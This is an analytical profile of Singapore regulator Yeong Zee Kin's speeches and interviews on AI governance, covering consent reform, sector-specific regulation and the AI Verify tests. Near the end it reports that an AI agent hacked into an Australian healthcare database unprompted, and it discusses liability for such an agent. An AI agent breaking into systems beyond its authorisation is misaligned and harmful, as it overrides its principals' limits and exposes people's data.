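# Yeong Zee Kin's speeches and interviews on trustworthy AI

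## Who Yeong Zee Kin is and how he came to argue for accountability

Yeong Zee Kin is a Singaporean lawyer and former data protection regulator. His best-known work is the Model AI Governance Framework (the Model Framework), voluntary guidance for companies that Singapore first issued in January 2019. For several years he gave speeches and interviews to explain the thinking behind it. These talks are about trustworthy AI, meaning AI whose owners can show other people that it is fair, explainable, safe and under human control. The most important part of this definition is that owners must be able to show these things. That requirement comes from data protection law, where Yeong was asking the same of companies more than a year before he had an AI framework to discuss.

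Until the end of March 2023, Yeong held two government posts at once. As Deputy Commissioner of the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), Singapore's data protection regulator, he oversaw enforcement of the Personal Data Protection Act 2012 (PDPA), the law on how private organisations handle personal data. As an Assistant Chief Executive of the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), he oversaw strategy for developing the AI and data industry, according to the speaker notes in *Exploring Trends* (2021), an event programme from the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank. He therefore both policed companies' use of personal data and encouraged them to do more with it, and much of what he argues is an attempt to show that these two jobs do not conflict.

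Yeong became Chief Executive of the Singapore Academy of Law (SAL), a development body for the legal profession, on 1 April 2023, according to *Yeong Zee Kin appointed Singapore Academy of Law Chief Executive*, a notice from his old department in London, the Centre for Commercial Law Studies. He still holds the post. SAL lists him on its leadership page, and he gave the title in *Law Reform in Practice* (2026), his slides for a law reform conference in July 2026. Before April 2023 he spoke as a government official, including in every talk and interview on consent described below.

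According to the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) biography *Yeong Zee Kin*, Yeong had already run SAL's legal research portal, LawNet, between 2003 and 2005, on secondment from the Attorney-General's Chambers, and had also been a technology partner at the law firm Rajah & Tann. He belonged to the expert group that developed the 2019 AI Principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies. The G20 governments endorsed those principles the same year. Future of Privacy Forum's *Yeong Zee Kin* also lists him as an observer on the European Commission's expert group on AI, which finished its work in June 2020.

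Accounts of his part in the PDPA differ. Shortly before he left the regulator, IAPP credited him with overseeing both the Act's development in 2012 and its amendment in 2020. DealStreetAsia's *Yeong Zee Kin*, a conference biography, credits him only with its review and amendment between 2018 and 2020. The narrower claim is safer, and it is the relevant one here because the amendment put into law much of what he had been arguing for.

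### The Model Framework

The Model Framework grew out of a discussion paper on AI and personal data that appeared in June 2018. Yeong's biographers say he spearheaded the work, though the document is the PDPC's and incorporates comments from companies and experts in Singapore and abroad. His clearest short account of the framework is *Keynote Speech by Deputy Commissioner, Mr Yeong Zee Kin* (2019), which he gave in Nanjing on 10 May of that year. He told his audience that a global survey had found many existing ethical principles for AI, with a common core despite cultural differences. The framework reduces that core to two guiding principles: decisions that companies make with AI should be explainable, transparent and fair, and AI systems should be human-centric. Singapore wanted to add practical steps that companies could take to apply the principles, and the framework groups these steps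 into four areas.

The first is internal governance. Deploying AI involves a series of decisions, from product design to the choice of training data, and the right person in the company should be responsible for each. The second is the degree of human involvement, which should match how much a decision affects someone. Yeong's example was travel insurance. In such a competitive market, he said, letting software approve applications with no human in the loop is "probably harmless". He thought this was probably unsuitable for judging a claim from a policyholder injured on vacation.

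The third area is the handling of data and models. Training data should represent the people the product is meant for, and the company should keep provenance records (where the data came from) and audit logs (what the system did) so that it can later explain why the model made a particular recommendation. The fourth area is communication with customers, who should understand the AI feature, have some control over it and know how to ask for a review of a decision. Much of this is ordinary management. *Responsible AI Made Easy for Organisations* (2020), a one-page summary from PDPC, lists staff training and regular tuning of the model, for example.

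PDPC published the second edition of its *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* in January 2020, along with a collection of company case studies and a companion document, the *Implementation and Self-Assessment Guide for Organizations* (ISAGO). It produced ISAGO with the World Economic Forum's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution. Companies use the guide to compare their processes with the framework, then find and fix the gaps. The framework and the guide are voluntary, as is AI Verify, the testing software that Singapore added in 2022. PDPC described the framework as "accountability-based" in its notice of the new edition, *Second Edition of Model AI Governance Framework Now Available* (2020).

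### From consent clauses to accountability

Yeong uses "accountability" to mean an organisation's duty to manage the risks of its data or AI and be able to show that it has done so. He had earlier emphasised consent. When OpenGov Asia (2017) asked him in the spring of 2017 how to protect personal data without stifling innovation, he answered that well-crafted consent clauses were the "pre-eminent mode" of respecting customers and building trust. He said companies that wanted to use data in a new way should go back to the customer and refresh the consent, though he also mentioned that the PDPC was reviewing the consent-based regime.

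By the autumn his emphasis had changed greatly, and on 28 September Yeong (2017), in *Keynote Speech by Mr Yeong Zee Kin, Deputy Commissioner of PDPC*, announced a "pivot from compliance to accountability" to the world's privacy commissioners in Hong Kong. Part of the reason was that his investigators kept finding consent clauses so broad that they permitted almost anything. In one published decision the PDPC had refused to let a company rely on such a clause. The data had also changed. When Singapore drafted the PDPA, people supplied most personal data themselves, but companies were now generating a growing share from customers' activity or simply observing it. He wanted the law to discourage broad consent given in advance and to offer other legal grounds alongside consent. The plan, which a minister had announced that July, had three stages: guides and self-assessment tools, then a certificate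 for well-run companies, then an amendment to the Act.

He gave his plainest definition of accountability in May 2019, in The Edge Singapore's *Moving from compliance to accountability*. The article is labelled "Brought to you by IMDA", so it is closer to agency publicity than to journalism, and nobody pressed him. He said a company with a checkbox attitude turns the regulations into a list, ticks the items and thinks it has finished. An accountable company works out what the rules are for, devises measures to suit its business and makes sure its staff follow them, so that when something goes wrong it can "provide an account of what you have done". Under checkbox compliance, he said, a very broad consent clause makes a lot of things permissible. An accountable company also asks whether it should do the thing at all and whether the customer would appreciate it.

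Nine days later, in *Keynote Speech by Deputy Commissioner, Mr Yeong Zee Kin*, Yeong (2019) told a business audience in Singapore that the PDPA had always made organisations responsible for the data they held, and that the principle went back to a voluntary code of 2003. He insisted that the change was one of emphasis, not a revolution. That is a fair description of section 11 of the Act, which he cited, but it understates the rest of the speech. He also said the regulator meant to let companies reuse data they already held, for innovation, without seeking fresh consent. Because the system had relied on consent, this was a real change in who decides how data is used.

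In January 2020, at a data security summit in Zhuhai, Yeong also argued that companies have to look for risks before a breach happens. Even companies that comply with the law suffer breaches, he said, and a remedy afterwards is insufficient because nobody can reverse the harm to customers (Yeong, 2020, *Keynote Speech by Deputy Commissioner, Mr Yeong Zee Kin*). It is hard to say how much of this thinking was his own. The speech divides accountability into three perspectives (the organisation, the system of regulation, the world outside), and the then Commissioner, Tan Kiat How, had used the same division in almost identical words six months earlier, in a speech on the regulator's website (PDPC, 2019). Yeong was stating the regulator's position, which he had probably helped to write.

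### What machine learning does to consent

The connection to AI is clearest in an interview with GovInsider, a magazine about government technology. The interview is undated, but its references to events of the previous December place it in early 2020. The editors later corrected errors about the scope of the PDPA and the Model Framework, so Yeong's quoted words are more reliable than the text around them.

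His argument starts from how companies train machine learning models, which is on large stores of data, often collected for another purpose. A company cannot always foresee every use it will find for its data, but consent under Singapore's law covered only stated purposes. To take an example that is not Yeong's, suppose an online shop collects customers' addresses to deliver parcels, and three years later wants to train a model on its order history to spot stolen credit cards. The customers never agreed to that. If the shop had written a consent clause vague enough to include any use, a practice Yeong had complained of in Hong Kong, customers would have learned nothing from it. If it had written an honest, narrow clause, it would now lack consent to train the model. So consent at the point of collection protects people less than it seems to, and it also blocks reuse "even when there is no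 adverse impact on individuals".

He gave two further cases in which asking for consent makes little sense. A sensor in a public space often has no screen or other interface for asking people before it starts recording. And in detecting fraud or money laundering, consent is not "desirable or appropriate", presumably because the people of most interest would refuse it. The second case is stronger because it is a matter of principle, whereas the first is a practical obstacle that better design might partly remove.

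He still saw a place for consent. Where a company needs it, he favoured what he called dynamic consent, in which a notice pops up just before the company shares the data, or users choose on a dashboard how much they are willing to share. Where the company doesn't need consent, he thought it should assess the risk of the new use, reduce it and be ready to show that it did.

Singapore's 2020 amendments to the PDPA followed this reasoning and added two exceptions to consent. The business improvement exception lets a company use personal data internally to develop and improve its products and services. The broader legitimate interests exception requires the company to weigh the benefits of a use against the risks to the individual. *Opening Remarks by Commissioner, Mr Lew Chuen Hong*, a speech Lew gave in July 2022 after becoming Commissioner, put Yeong's example of fraud detection under legitimate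 interests. In *The driving force behind personal data protection*, a January 2022 interview by Navarro for IMDA's website, Yeong compared data protection and data innovation to the twin engines of a plane, which must both work for it to take off.

### Who judges the harm

The obvious objection is that this moves judgment from the individual to the company. Under an exception to consent, the business that stands to gain from a new use of data also decides whether that use hurts anyone, whereas consent leaves the final decision to the person the data describes. Leandro Aguirre, a deputy privacy commissioner in the Philippines, defended the arrangement on a panel that Yeong moderated in November 2022. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Event Report*, he said companies can assess the effects of processing better than customers who may not understand everything put in front of them.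 Companies surely do know more about those effects, but his argument doesn't address their interest in approving the new use.

Yeong offered three safeguards. The first is the data protection impact assessment, in which a company measures the risks of a new use and plans how to reduce them before going ahead. This was a recommendation when he spoke to GovInsider. In 2022 he told Navarro that the amended Act mandated practices like risk assessment, although the company still does the assessment itself.

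His second safeguard is certification. To earn the Data Protection Trustmark, a company submits its practices to an independent review, and it renews the certificate every three years. The scheme's weakness, at least early on, was that few organisations held the certificate. The Trustmark launched in January 2019, and by that July 12 organisations held it, while 30,000 had registered data protection officers with the PDPC, according to the communications minister's *Opening Remarks by Minister S Iswaran* (2019).

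The amendments made the third, breach notification, compulsory. In May 2019 Yeong had given three reasons for it: customers who hear of a leak can change their passwords or cancel their cards, the regulator can help contain the damage, and the reports show the regulator where problems are developing. He paired notification with an incentive. A company that caught a breach early and had a plan ready could offer the PDPC an undertaking to carry out that plan instead of undergoing a full investigation, provided the result was at least as good. These measures are sensible against leaks, but they don't help a customer whose data stays secure while the company uses it in a way she would have refused.

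Some of Yeong's fellow panellists wanted firmer limits. At a session he moderated in September 2021, the Sydney lawyer Peter Leonard argued for more exceptions to consent, but only if individuals kept real control over their data. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Event Report*, express consent would still be required for sensitive data, including children's data, and for processing that people could not reasonably expect. The last category complicates Yeong's argument, because customers often could not have expected a use that the company itself could not list in advance.

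It was also unclear whether companies would use the new exceptions. Yeong had asked businesses to be able to show their work, but on the 2022 panel Rajesh Sreenivasan, a partner at Yeong's old firm, said that many lawyers still told their clients to rely on consent, because a completed form is easier to produce than a reasoned assessment. Laura Gardner of Microsoft added that companies worried the regulator might disagree with how they weighed interests.

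### At the Seminar and the Week

The PDPC's annual event was a Personal Data Protection Seminar in 2018 and 2019 and a Personal Data Protection Week in 2021 and 2022. There appears to be no published text of a speech by Yeong at any of them. The minister, S Iswaran, opened both Seminars, according to the texts of his remarks, the earlier of which is *Opening Remarks by Mr S Iswaran, Minister for Communications and Information* (2018).

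The September 2021 session was part of PDP Week, and the Future of Privacy Forum listed Yeong as its chair and opening speaker. He suggested that regulators and companies collect real cases in which they could agree that asking for consent is unnecessary, and that each country fit the answer into its own law. The only account of his 2022 appearance is a paragraph from a law firm, Goodwins' *Personal Data Protection (PDP) Week 2022* (2022). He spoke on a panel about what the PDPC looks for in accountable data use, how it rewards companies with recognition and how undertakings work.

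In July 2026 the Week became the Singapore Data Festival, and Yeong returned to it as head of SAL. The Asian Business Law Institute (ABLI, 2026) reported that he sat on a panel about using AI for compliance work. He also sat on one about biometric data and wearable devices. The PDPC opened the festival with guidelines on personal data in generative AI. Koek and Curatella (2026), in *FPF at the Singapore Data Festival 2026*, report that a company asking for consent to train a model must now say so specifically, rather than use a general phrase about developing new products. This requirement continues Yeong's 2017 campaign against broad clauses. But Koek and Curatella also report that a company that scrapes personal data from the public web can rely on an existing exception for publicly available data and need not ask for consent.

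The wearables panel returned to the subject of sensors without screens, which now include glasses and robots that record all the time. The speakers agreed that existing data protection principles are broad enough to cover such devices, but they were less sure about bystanders. An indicator light helps only those who notice it and know what it means, and in Singapore the exceptions for public data and personal use may leave bystanders with little recourse.

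## Whether AI needs new laws: interviews and articles, 2020 to 2025

Some of the panellists thought existing data protection principles could cover smart glasses. Yeong had set out the same approach for AI as a whole about six years earlier. His fullest statement of it is an interview with Angela Daly, a law lecturer at the University of Strathclyde, and Aishwarya Natarajan of the Konrad Adenauer Stiftung (KAS), a German political foundation. They asked him in several ways whether AI needs its own laws. He answered that it was too early, and that any new rules should suit particular industries.

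The interview is undated but almost certainly comes from 2020. Yeong mentions an OECD network of AI experts that began "early this year" and the self-assessment guide that Singapore published in January 2020. Another interview in the same KAS series is with the UN official who was preparing for the organisation's 75th anniversary, which fell in 2020. Yeong was still a government official and seems to have answered in writing, since he refers the reader back to "question 4" in one reply, so his answers probably give a considered official position.

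### The case for waiting

Yeong's first reason was that companies had not worked with AI long enough to develop best practices, so he said governance had to be "voluntary and light-touch for now". This worry is reasonable, because good safety rules often codify what careful firms already do, and in 2020 legislators had few such practices to copy. But it is an argument for delaying laws, and it gets weaker with every year that companies use AI.

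He also worried that the expense of complying with rules could lead a company trying out an uncertain new use of AI to give it up. Yeong gave no figures and named no product that regulation had stopped, so this is a prediction, though a plausible one. But he also said that trust is key to whether people adopt AI. If customers avoid AI products because nobody has to make them safe, early rules might instead increase adoption.

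Companies still had to obey Singapore's existing laws. Yeong mentioned the PDPA, the road traffic rules for trials of self-driving cars, and the law on defective products and negligence, which might settle who pays when an AI system hurts someone. He wanted lawyers to work out how these laws apply before anyone drafted new ones, and the government had set up a research programme at Singapore Management University in 2018 to do that. Parliament could fill any gaps the research found. It had already amended the Road Traffic Act to let companies test self-driving cars on public roads.

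Daly and Natarajan pointed out that AI systems can be opaque and unpredictable, which makes it hard to check whether they comply with existing law. Yeong replied that companies should make their systems auditable and traceable, so that people can find the likely cause of a wrong decision and apply ordinary legal principles to it. That makes sense, but applying existing law then depends on the company's records, and the Model Framework, which asks companies to keep those records, is voluntary. Someone suing a company that kept no logs may be unable to prove a valid claim.

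### One model in a shop and in a car

Yeong thought that regulation should follow the effect AI has on consumers and the market, and that rules should "ideally be sector specific". His example was a model that recognises objects in images. An online shop can use it to find shoes similar to one in a customer's photo, and if it makes a mistake, the customer sees irrelevant results. A self-driving car can use the same model to recognise road signs and people in its path, where a mistake could kill someone.

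A law that set one standard for object-recognition models would be either too strict for the shop or too lax for the car. Yeong added that the rules for the car would probably apply the required standard to the whole system of detection and response, including the braking, rather than to the model alone. A car with an excellent model but slow brakes should fail. A transport regulator is more likely than a general AI regulator to have the knowledge of cars needed to judge this.

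For this reason he said regulation should not focus on sorting AI into high and low risk, although he agreed that this was possible. Instead, he encouraged companies to assess whether their own system is high-risk or low-risk in the context where they use it, and then to reduce the risk. This moves the classification from the legislator to the company, just as his data protection reforms moved the judgment about harm from the customer to the company.

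The EU later passed the AI Act, which ranks many systems by the risk of what people use them for, such as hiring or medical care, so it would not treat the shop and the car alike either. The two approaches differ mostly on who decides which uses are dangerous and whether one statute should list them.

Yeong called AI "neutral", meaning that its effects depend on how it is applied. But he added that AI, unlike earlier technologies, can learn and make decisions autonomously, and that without set boundaries it might make decisions that go against a society's moral and policy standards. He made this point in passing in 2020, but it has since become the hardest part of deciding whether AI needs new laws.

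### When nobody knows the use in advance

The shop-and-car example works because somebody has already decided where the model will be used. Often nobody has made that decision for generative AI, which produces text or images on request. The same chatbot can write a birthday poem and then advise the same person about chest pain.

Ansgar Koene, who led AI ethics and regulation at the accounting firm EY, made this objection in June 2023 at Asia Tech x Singapore, a government-backed technology conference. He said that bicycles, cars and trucks each have their own rules, but generative AI is like a one-size-fits-all vehicle. Because the regulator cannot know which of the three the user means to drive, he argued, it cannot easily tell which risks the user faces or which rules to impose. Teng reported his remarks in *Navigating the perilous road of Generative AI*, a GovInsider article that doesn't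 identify the session. But the event programme, Asia Tech x Singapore's *ATxAI 2023*, lists Koene on only one panel, on whether current approaches to AI governance were effective. Yeong, who had left government two months earlier, moderated that panel.

Koene's point seriously weakens the case for a purely sector-specific approach but doesn't defeat it. When a hospital or bank buys a chatbot, the health or financial regulator can still set rules for its use. But the approach has trouble covering people who use the chatbot directly and the company that built it, because neither belongs to a particular sector.

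The panel spent much of its time on how to divide duties between developers, who build a model, and deployers, who put it to use. *Asia Tech x Artificial Intelligence (ATxAI) 2023*, a summary by AI Verify Foundation, the body behind Singapore's AI testing software, reports that the panellists wanted clear responsibilities for each. They agreed unanimously on the need for more transparency about a model's training data, how it operates, and what people should and should not use it for. Stated limits on use would partly answer Koene, because a deployer who ignored them could hardly blame the developer, but they would do little for members of the public who never read them.

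Kay Firth-Butterfield, of a World Economic Forum centre for trustworthy technology, asked what incentive developers have to improve their models' answers if they face no liability for plainly wrong ones. Teng also reports her example of an emergency doctor who gets a wrong diagnosis from a language model, which raises the question of whether the doctor or the people who trained the model are liable. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, another panellist, said that a technology that learns from data can never count as neutral or unbiased. He used "neutral" in a different sense from Yeong, but his point weakens Yeong's example a little, because a model that recognises some people less reliably than others has that defect in both the shop and the car.

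Neither account of the panel attributes any opinion to Yeong. He gave his view that September in a video interview at TechLaw.Fest, SAL's technology conference. According to the written summary in Singapore Academy of Law's *AI & Law*, he said the legal issues remain largely the same but the tools bring new difficulties. For example, fake images are harder to detect because more people can make them, and in larger numbers. He also said that what people want from AI varies with context. They want safety and predictability in medicine, and fairness where a system handles personal data. This extends his 2020 argument but does not solve Koene's problem, since the regulator may not know the context.

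### The twin engines of 2024

By August 2024 the EU's AI Act was in force, and Yeong explained in The Straits Times why Singapore had no equivalent. In *Singapore's twin engine approach to AI regulation* (2024), he divided the world's AI laws into three types. Targeted laws, such as the Chinese and European rules on systems that recommend content on online platforms, deal with one application. A second type extends data protection to AI whenever it uses personal data. The AI Act is the third type, an overarching law that regulates AI systems according to their risks.

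Yeong cited Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, as saying that Singapore had no immediate plans for an overarching AI law. It preferred to use existing laws and update them where they proved inadequate. Yeong gave the example of Singapore's misinformation laws, which apply to a misleading picture whether a person altered it by hand or an AI system generated it. He also noted that the Penal Code covers sextortion with real intimate images or with deepfakes. The harm is the same in each case, so a separate law for each tool makes little sense. Yeong acknowledged that this approach assumes AI is "merely a tool".

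He also pointed out that institutions can limit AI without regulation by declining to use it. The Chief Justice had said that judging should remain a largely human endeavour, and Yeong believed any departure from that needed careful thought.

The title refers to his claim that Singapore gives "equal emphasis" to two engines, AI adoption and consumer protection. (In 2022 he had used the same image for data protection and data innovation.) The examples he gave are less balanced. To support AI adoption, he listed new legislation that gives developers more freedom. The Copyright Act 2021 lets them train models on copyrighted works to which they have lawful access, and the amended PDPA lets them reuse personal data for research and business improvement, though they must first try to build the model with anonymised data. For consumers, he listed mainly guidance from the PDPC and the medical devices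 regulator on how existing law applies.

This guidance explains binding law. For instance, a company can't register an AI medical device without meeting the regulator's requirements. But the article opens with two other problems, opaque algorithms that assign jobs to gig workers and opaque algorithms that set prices for consumers. Yeong never says which existing law deals with either.

His conclusion changed little between 2020 and 2024. He still put existing law first, preferred rules for particular uses and accepted new legislation where there was a gap. "We are ready to introduce new laws if necessary", he wrote, which is close to what he had told KAS. But his reasons changed. In the 2024 article he didn't repeat his arguments about compliance costs and industry's inexperience. He said instead that effective regulation requires objective ways of measuring whether an AI system meets a standard,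 and that Singapore was still developing them. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) gave a similar reason in early 2026, when it told Parliament that testing standards were "still developing" and that it would update its policies as they matured.

Yeong did not say what would make a new law necessary. Without criteria for deciding this, a government can say indefinitely that it is ready to legislate.

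In January 2026 his own academy, the Singapore Academy of Law, recommended reforms to one of the laws he had praised. Its report, *Reform of the Computational Data Analysis Exception 2025*, addresses the part of the Copyright Act that covers machine learning. The report thanks people from both sides of the dispute for discussions, including the vice president of a publishers' association and a lawyer at Microsoft.

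### What lawyers already owe

Yeong's statements about his own profession are a useful test of his approach, because lawyers already have strict duties and now use generative AI for much of their work. In 2023, a few months into his job at SAL, he told the magazine Asian Legal Business that lawyers must start using these tools to learn their limits. A lawyer who tries ChatGPT will learn that her prompts go to the provider, which may train future models on them, and will know to leave out clients' secrets. He expected people to search for law by asking questions instead of typing keywords, but lawyers would still need to know the law, including the cases that go against their clients.

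His May 2024 letter to The Straits Times, *Taking Steps To Help Lawyers Prepare For Gen AI Age* (Yeong, 2024), was more concerned with training. He wrote that generative AI is a good servant but can be a terrible master, and that "there must be guardrails". But the measures he went on to list were courses for all lawyers, extra training for new lawyers and for managers, better AI features in SAL's research portal, and conferences, none of which is a rule.

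He was firmer in October 2025. A lawyer had recently cited a case that an AI tool had made up, and The Straits Times had reported that some Singapore firms might dismiss staff who broke their AI policies. Yeong replied on behalf of SAL in the newspaper with *Use of Gen AI in legal practice must be balanced* (2025), calling the episode a reminder that "verification is a matter of professional duty". He wrote that no amount of engineering would make the technology infallible, so lawyers must check what it produces. He also recommended specialist research tools that draw on verified legal databases. One of his examples was LawNet, which SAL sells, so he had an interest in recommending it. The programme description for Reset with Lynlee's *Industry Insight*, an undated Money FM radio interview about legal careers, also lists human judgment among the topics.

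Yeong doesn't link any of this to his views on legislation, but it is fairly safe to infer that he was applying his 2020 position to a single profession. The lawyer who filed an invented case had broken a duty that existed long before ChatGPT, so no AI law was needed to make that conduct wrong.

But law is an unusually favourable example, because lawyers are bound by professional rules, and judges and opponents read what they file. Most chatbot users have none of these checks. Yeong told ALB that the average person would soon have a tool for generating legal documents. That person would have no professional duty to check the result and might not know how. A duty on the user also leaves Firth-Butterfield's question unanswered, because the company whose model invented the case pays no penalty.

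### Where Singapore stands in 2026

As of October 2026, Singapore still relied on existing law and voluntary guidance instead of a general AI law. MDDI (2025) told Parliament in October 2025 that broad legislation already covers many AI risks, and named the PDPA, the Workplace Fairness Act and the Broadcasting Act. According to CNA's *Singapore laws must keep pace with technologies yet to be invented* (2026), law minister Edwin Tong has said that Singapore no longer drafts laws only for today's technologies, and gave its rules on fake news and cybercrime as examples. If legislators plan well for future technologies, existing law will need fewer changes.

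The main addition since Yeong's article is a framework for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, such as booking travel or changing software. Teo announced it at Davos on 22 January 2026. Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* lists its four steps for companies: assess the risks and limit what an agent can do, make people accountable at critical points, apply technical controls throughout the agent's life, and inform and train users. IMDA wrote the framework almost three years after Yeong left, so it is not his work, but it clearly builds on the Model Framework and is also voluntary. The day before the launch, Teo advised companies to start with uses that are not very high-risk and said there were transactions where trying out agents "may not be such a good idea", according to The Star's *Singapore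 launches framework to safeguard against rogue AI agents* (2026).

Members of Parliament have asked the question that Yeong left open. In May 2026 the opposition MP Sylvia Lim asked what would turn the agent framework into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors, and how the ministry could ensure human accountability when companies need not disclose that they are using an agent (MDDI, 2026). In July Alex Yeo quoted the government's promise to "regulate or legislate where necessary and effective" and asked which thresholds would trigger it (MDDI, 2026). In a later answer, MDDI named the factors it weighs rather than any thresholds. Yeong would recognise all of these factors: how companies deploy the technology, what harms may arise and how well existing measures work.

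Outside observers tend to describe the approach as a trade-off. Harjani's *Where Is Singapore's AI Regulation Headed?* (2025), an essay in a US policy journal, opens with a television presenter calling Singapore "pretty relaxed" about AI. The deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, replied that a "very light touch" keeps the rules flexible while the technology changes. RVO's *Singapore's AI Ecosystem* (2026), a report from the Dutch government's enterprise agency, contrasts Singapore's soft law, industry collaboration and sector-specific focus with the EU's hard law, top-down regulation and focus on risk.

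The case for flexibility is fairly strong with AI agents, since a statute drafted in 2020 would hardly have mentioned them. But a company can ignore a voluntary framework without penalty until it breaks some other law, and careless companies are the most likely to ignore one.

Finance has gone furthest, and in the way Yeong recommended. In 2020 he gave the central bank's principles on fairness and ethics as his example of sector-specific guidance. On 7 October 2026 the central bank issued guidelines on managing AI risk that apply to every financial institution and every kind of AI, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). They take effect a year later and let each firm adapt its approach to its risks. They also settle part of what the 2023 panel was discussing, but only for finance. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable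 for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that a bank is accountable for the AI in its services even when another company built or runs it. This gives banks a reason to demand better models from developers, but it puts no direct duty on the developers.

The government has also begun to sound less sure that guidance will be enough. In July 2026 Teo said that the risks of agents are "honestly not completely well understood" (Young, 2026, *Risks of autonomous AI agents not yet fully understood*). In September she said that AI would in time need "similar set-ups" to those in civil aviation, where thousands of standards and regulations keep passengers safe (Lee, 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*). Much of aviation safety is compulsory, so a similar system for AI would be far from "light-touch", although she set no date for one.

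Then an OpenAI agent hacked into an Australian national healthcare database, the first known case of AI hacking a government network. Singapore's MPs asked whether the same could happen there. Teo replied that no agency had reported such an attack, and CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) reported that the government was considering tighter protection. Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state who had been Yeong's Commissioner at the PDPC, told Parliament on 7 October that existing guidelines and regulations apply to agents. *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* (Elysia Tan, 2026) reports that he also said the government was reviewing how to strengthen them for more autonomous systems.

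Yeong's approach is hardest to apply to AI agents that act without instructions. Existing law deals well with a person who uses AI to make a deepfake, because there is a culprit who acted intentionally. An agent that breaks into a database without anyone telling it to is harder to treat as merely a tool, and a court would have to work out whether its developer, deployer or user had done anything wrong.

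## Talks on turning AI principles into tests

Yeong wrote in 2024 that effective regulation requires objective ways of measuring AI. Singapore had been trying to build them for about three years by then, and he had presented the early attempts as a regulator, in Hong Kong in 2021 and at the AI Policy Summit in 2022. Both talks survive only as slides, so how he argued for the tests is much less clear than what he claimed for them.

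### The practical case, before there were tests

Slides from an older talk to the ASEAN Law Association, *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Singapore*, show Yeong's starting point. The association put them online in November 2019, but the talk probably dates from 2018, because in it Yeong still treats the Model Framework as something a new advisory council will produce.

He argued for responsible AI on commercial grounds. He cited a McKinsey estimate that companies had invested between US$26 billion and US$39 billion in AI in 2016, and said that responsible deployment would make consumers trust AI and be willing to use it. To bring this about, he offered the council, a discussion paper, a university research programme and a round table of regulators, none of which would help a customer tell a responsible company from one that only claimed to be.

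The rest of the talk was about distributed ledgers, such as blockchains: shared records that are very hard to alter. Yeong thought they made good audit trails. But data protection law requires companies to stop keeping personal data they no longer need, and nobody can delete a ledger entry. He asked whether throwing away the encryption key would be enough. A company that logs its AI's decisions about people has a milder version of this problem, because the records it would use to prove good conduct are also personal data.

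### From twelve principles to three measurements

On 22 November 2021, in *Regulators' Perspectives on AI, Technology and Personal Data Protection*, Yeong announced an "AI Governance Testing Framework" at a University of Hong Kong webinar. According to HKU Law (2021), he appeared alongside Hong Kong's privacy commissioner, and a senior official of the city's central bank was the commentator. Under the framework, companies would demonstrate responsible AI through "objective, verifiable tests" against twelve principles. Some of these sound testable, such as repeatability (the company can get the same result again) and reproducibility (an independent party can get it too). It is hard to imagine an objective test for the twelfth, which covers inclusive growth and the well-being of society and the environment.

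In his 2022 talk *Singapore's Approach to Building Trustworthy AI*, Yeong showed the AI Policy Summit an early working release of AI Verify with only eight rows of checks. Repeatability and reproducibility now shared a row. Security, data governance and the well-being of society no longer had their own rows, though parts of the first two still appeared elsewhere. Every row had a process check, which used documents to show how the company manages the system. Only three rows also had a technical test, which measured the model itself.

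| Principle | Technical test | Evidence for the process check |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | None | Policies or notices that tell affected people the system's intended use, limits and risks |
| Explainability | Which factors contribute to the model's output | What the company considered when it chose the model |
| Repeatability and reproducibility | None | Records of where the model and its data came from |
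| Safety | None | Risk assessments, steps to reduce known risks, a judgment on the risk that remains |
| Robustness | Whether the model performs as expected on unexpected input | A review of what could affect performance, including attacks |
| Fairness | Whether sensitive attributes bias the output, compared with the correct answers | A strategy for choosing fairness measures, and a definition of sensitive attributes that fits the law and the company's values |
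| Accountability | None | Clear internal arrangements for management to oversee the system |
| Human agency and oversight | None | A design that leaves people able to decide or take control |

Suppose the model ranks job applicants. The explainability test might show that years of experience counted most and home address counted a little, but someone still has to decide whether address should count at all. To test robustness, a tester could give the model a CV with missing dates and check whether the ranking still makes sense. The fairness test needs a "ground truth", here a list of which applicants were really qualified, to show whether the model makes more mistakes about one group than another. The system's owner specifies which attributes to test.

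This idea of fairness differs from the one Yeong described in Hong Kong, where he called a system fair if its decision stays the same when someone changes an attribute, such as the applicant's sex. The same model can meet one definition and fail the other.

The process checks are weaker evidence than the measurements. A risk assessment on file proves that the company did one, and a reader can judge its quality, but it doesn't show how the model behaves. Five of the eight rows, including safety, depend on documents alone.

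### Whose standard the model has to meet

In Hong Kong, Yeong said that Singapore's Model Framework "does not define ethical standards", and a year later he said that the country's other tool, AI Verify, "does not set ethical standards". AI Verify was meant to check companies' claims about how their systems perform.

In an invented example, 100 qualified men and 100 qualified women apply for jobs, and a hiring model selects 80 of the men and 60 of the women. The fairness test shows a gap of 20 percentage points. The company then decides whether that gap is acceptable.

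The company also chooses the measure, which affects whether a gap appears. Say the model also selects 20 unqualified men and 15 unqualified women. Of the 100 men it selects, 80 are qualified, and of the 75 women, 60 are. Its selections are correct 80% of the time for both sexes, so a company that uses this measure will find no gap. The model might also be fair by the Hong Kong definition. If it marks people down for career breaks, which women take more often, changing only the sex on each application will change none of its decisions.

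The slides give the reasons for this design only in fragments, but these can be pieced together. Testing was voluntary, so the tool had to be easy to use. Yeong presented it as a self-test that would ease companies' worries about commercial sensitivity. A company that had to give its model to an outsider, or risk a public failing grade, might well not test, and then even the company would not learn about the 20 points. Values also differ between countries and industries. More than 40 companies internationally had expressed interest in the pilot, and a single list of sensitive attributes or a single permitted gap would have suited some of them badly.

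These are good reasons for a first version, but a company can still decide that a 20-point gap is fine and then truthfully advertise that it has tested its model for fairness with a government tool. Many customers would take that to mean the model is fair. The process check somewhat limits what the company tests, because its definition of sensitive attributes must be consistent with legislation, but this requirement doesn't limit how large a gap the company may accept.

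So the value of the test depends heavily on who sees the number. A bank thinking of buying the hiring model could apply its own standard to the 20 points. Yeong planned different reports for managers, business partners, regulators and customers. His list did not include job applicants, the people a biased model would turn away.

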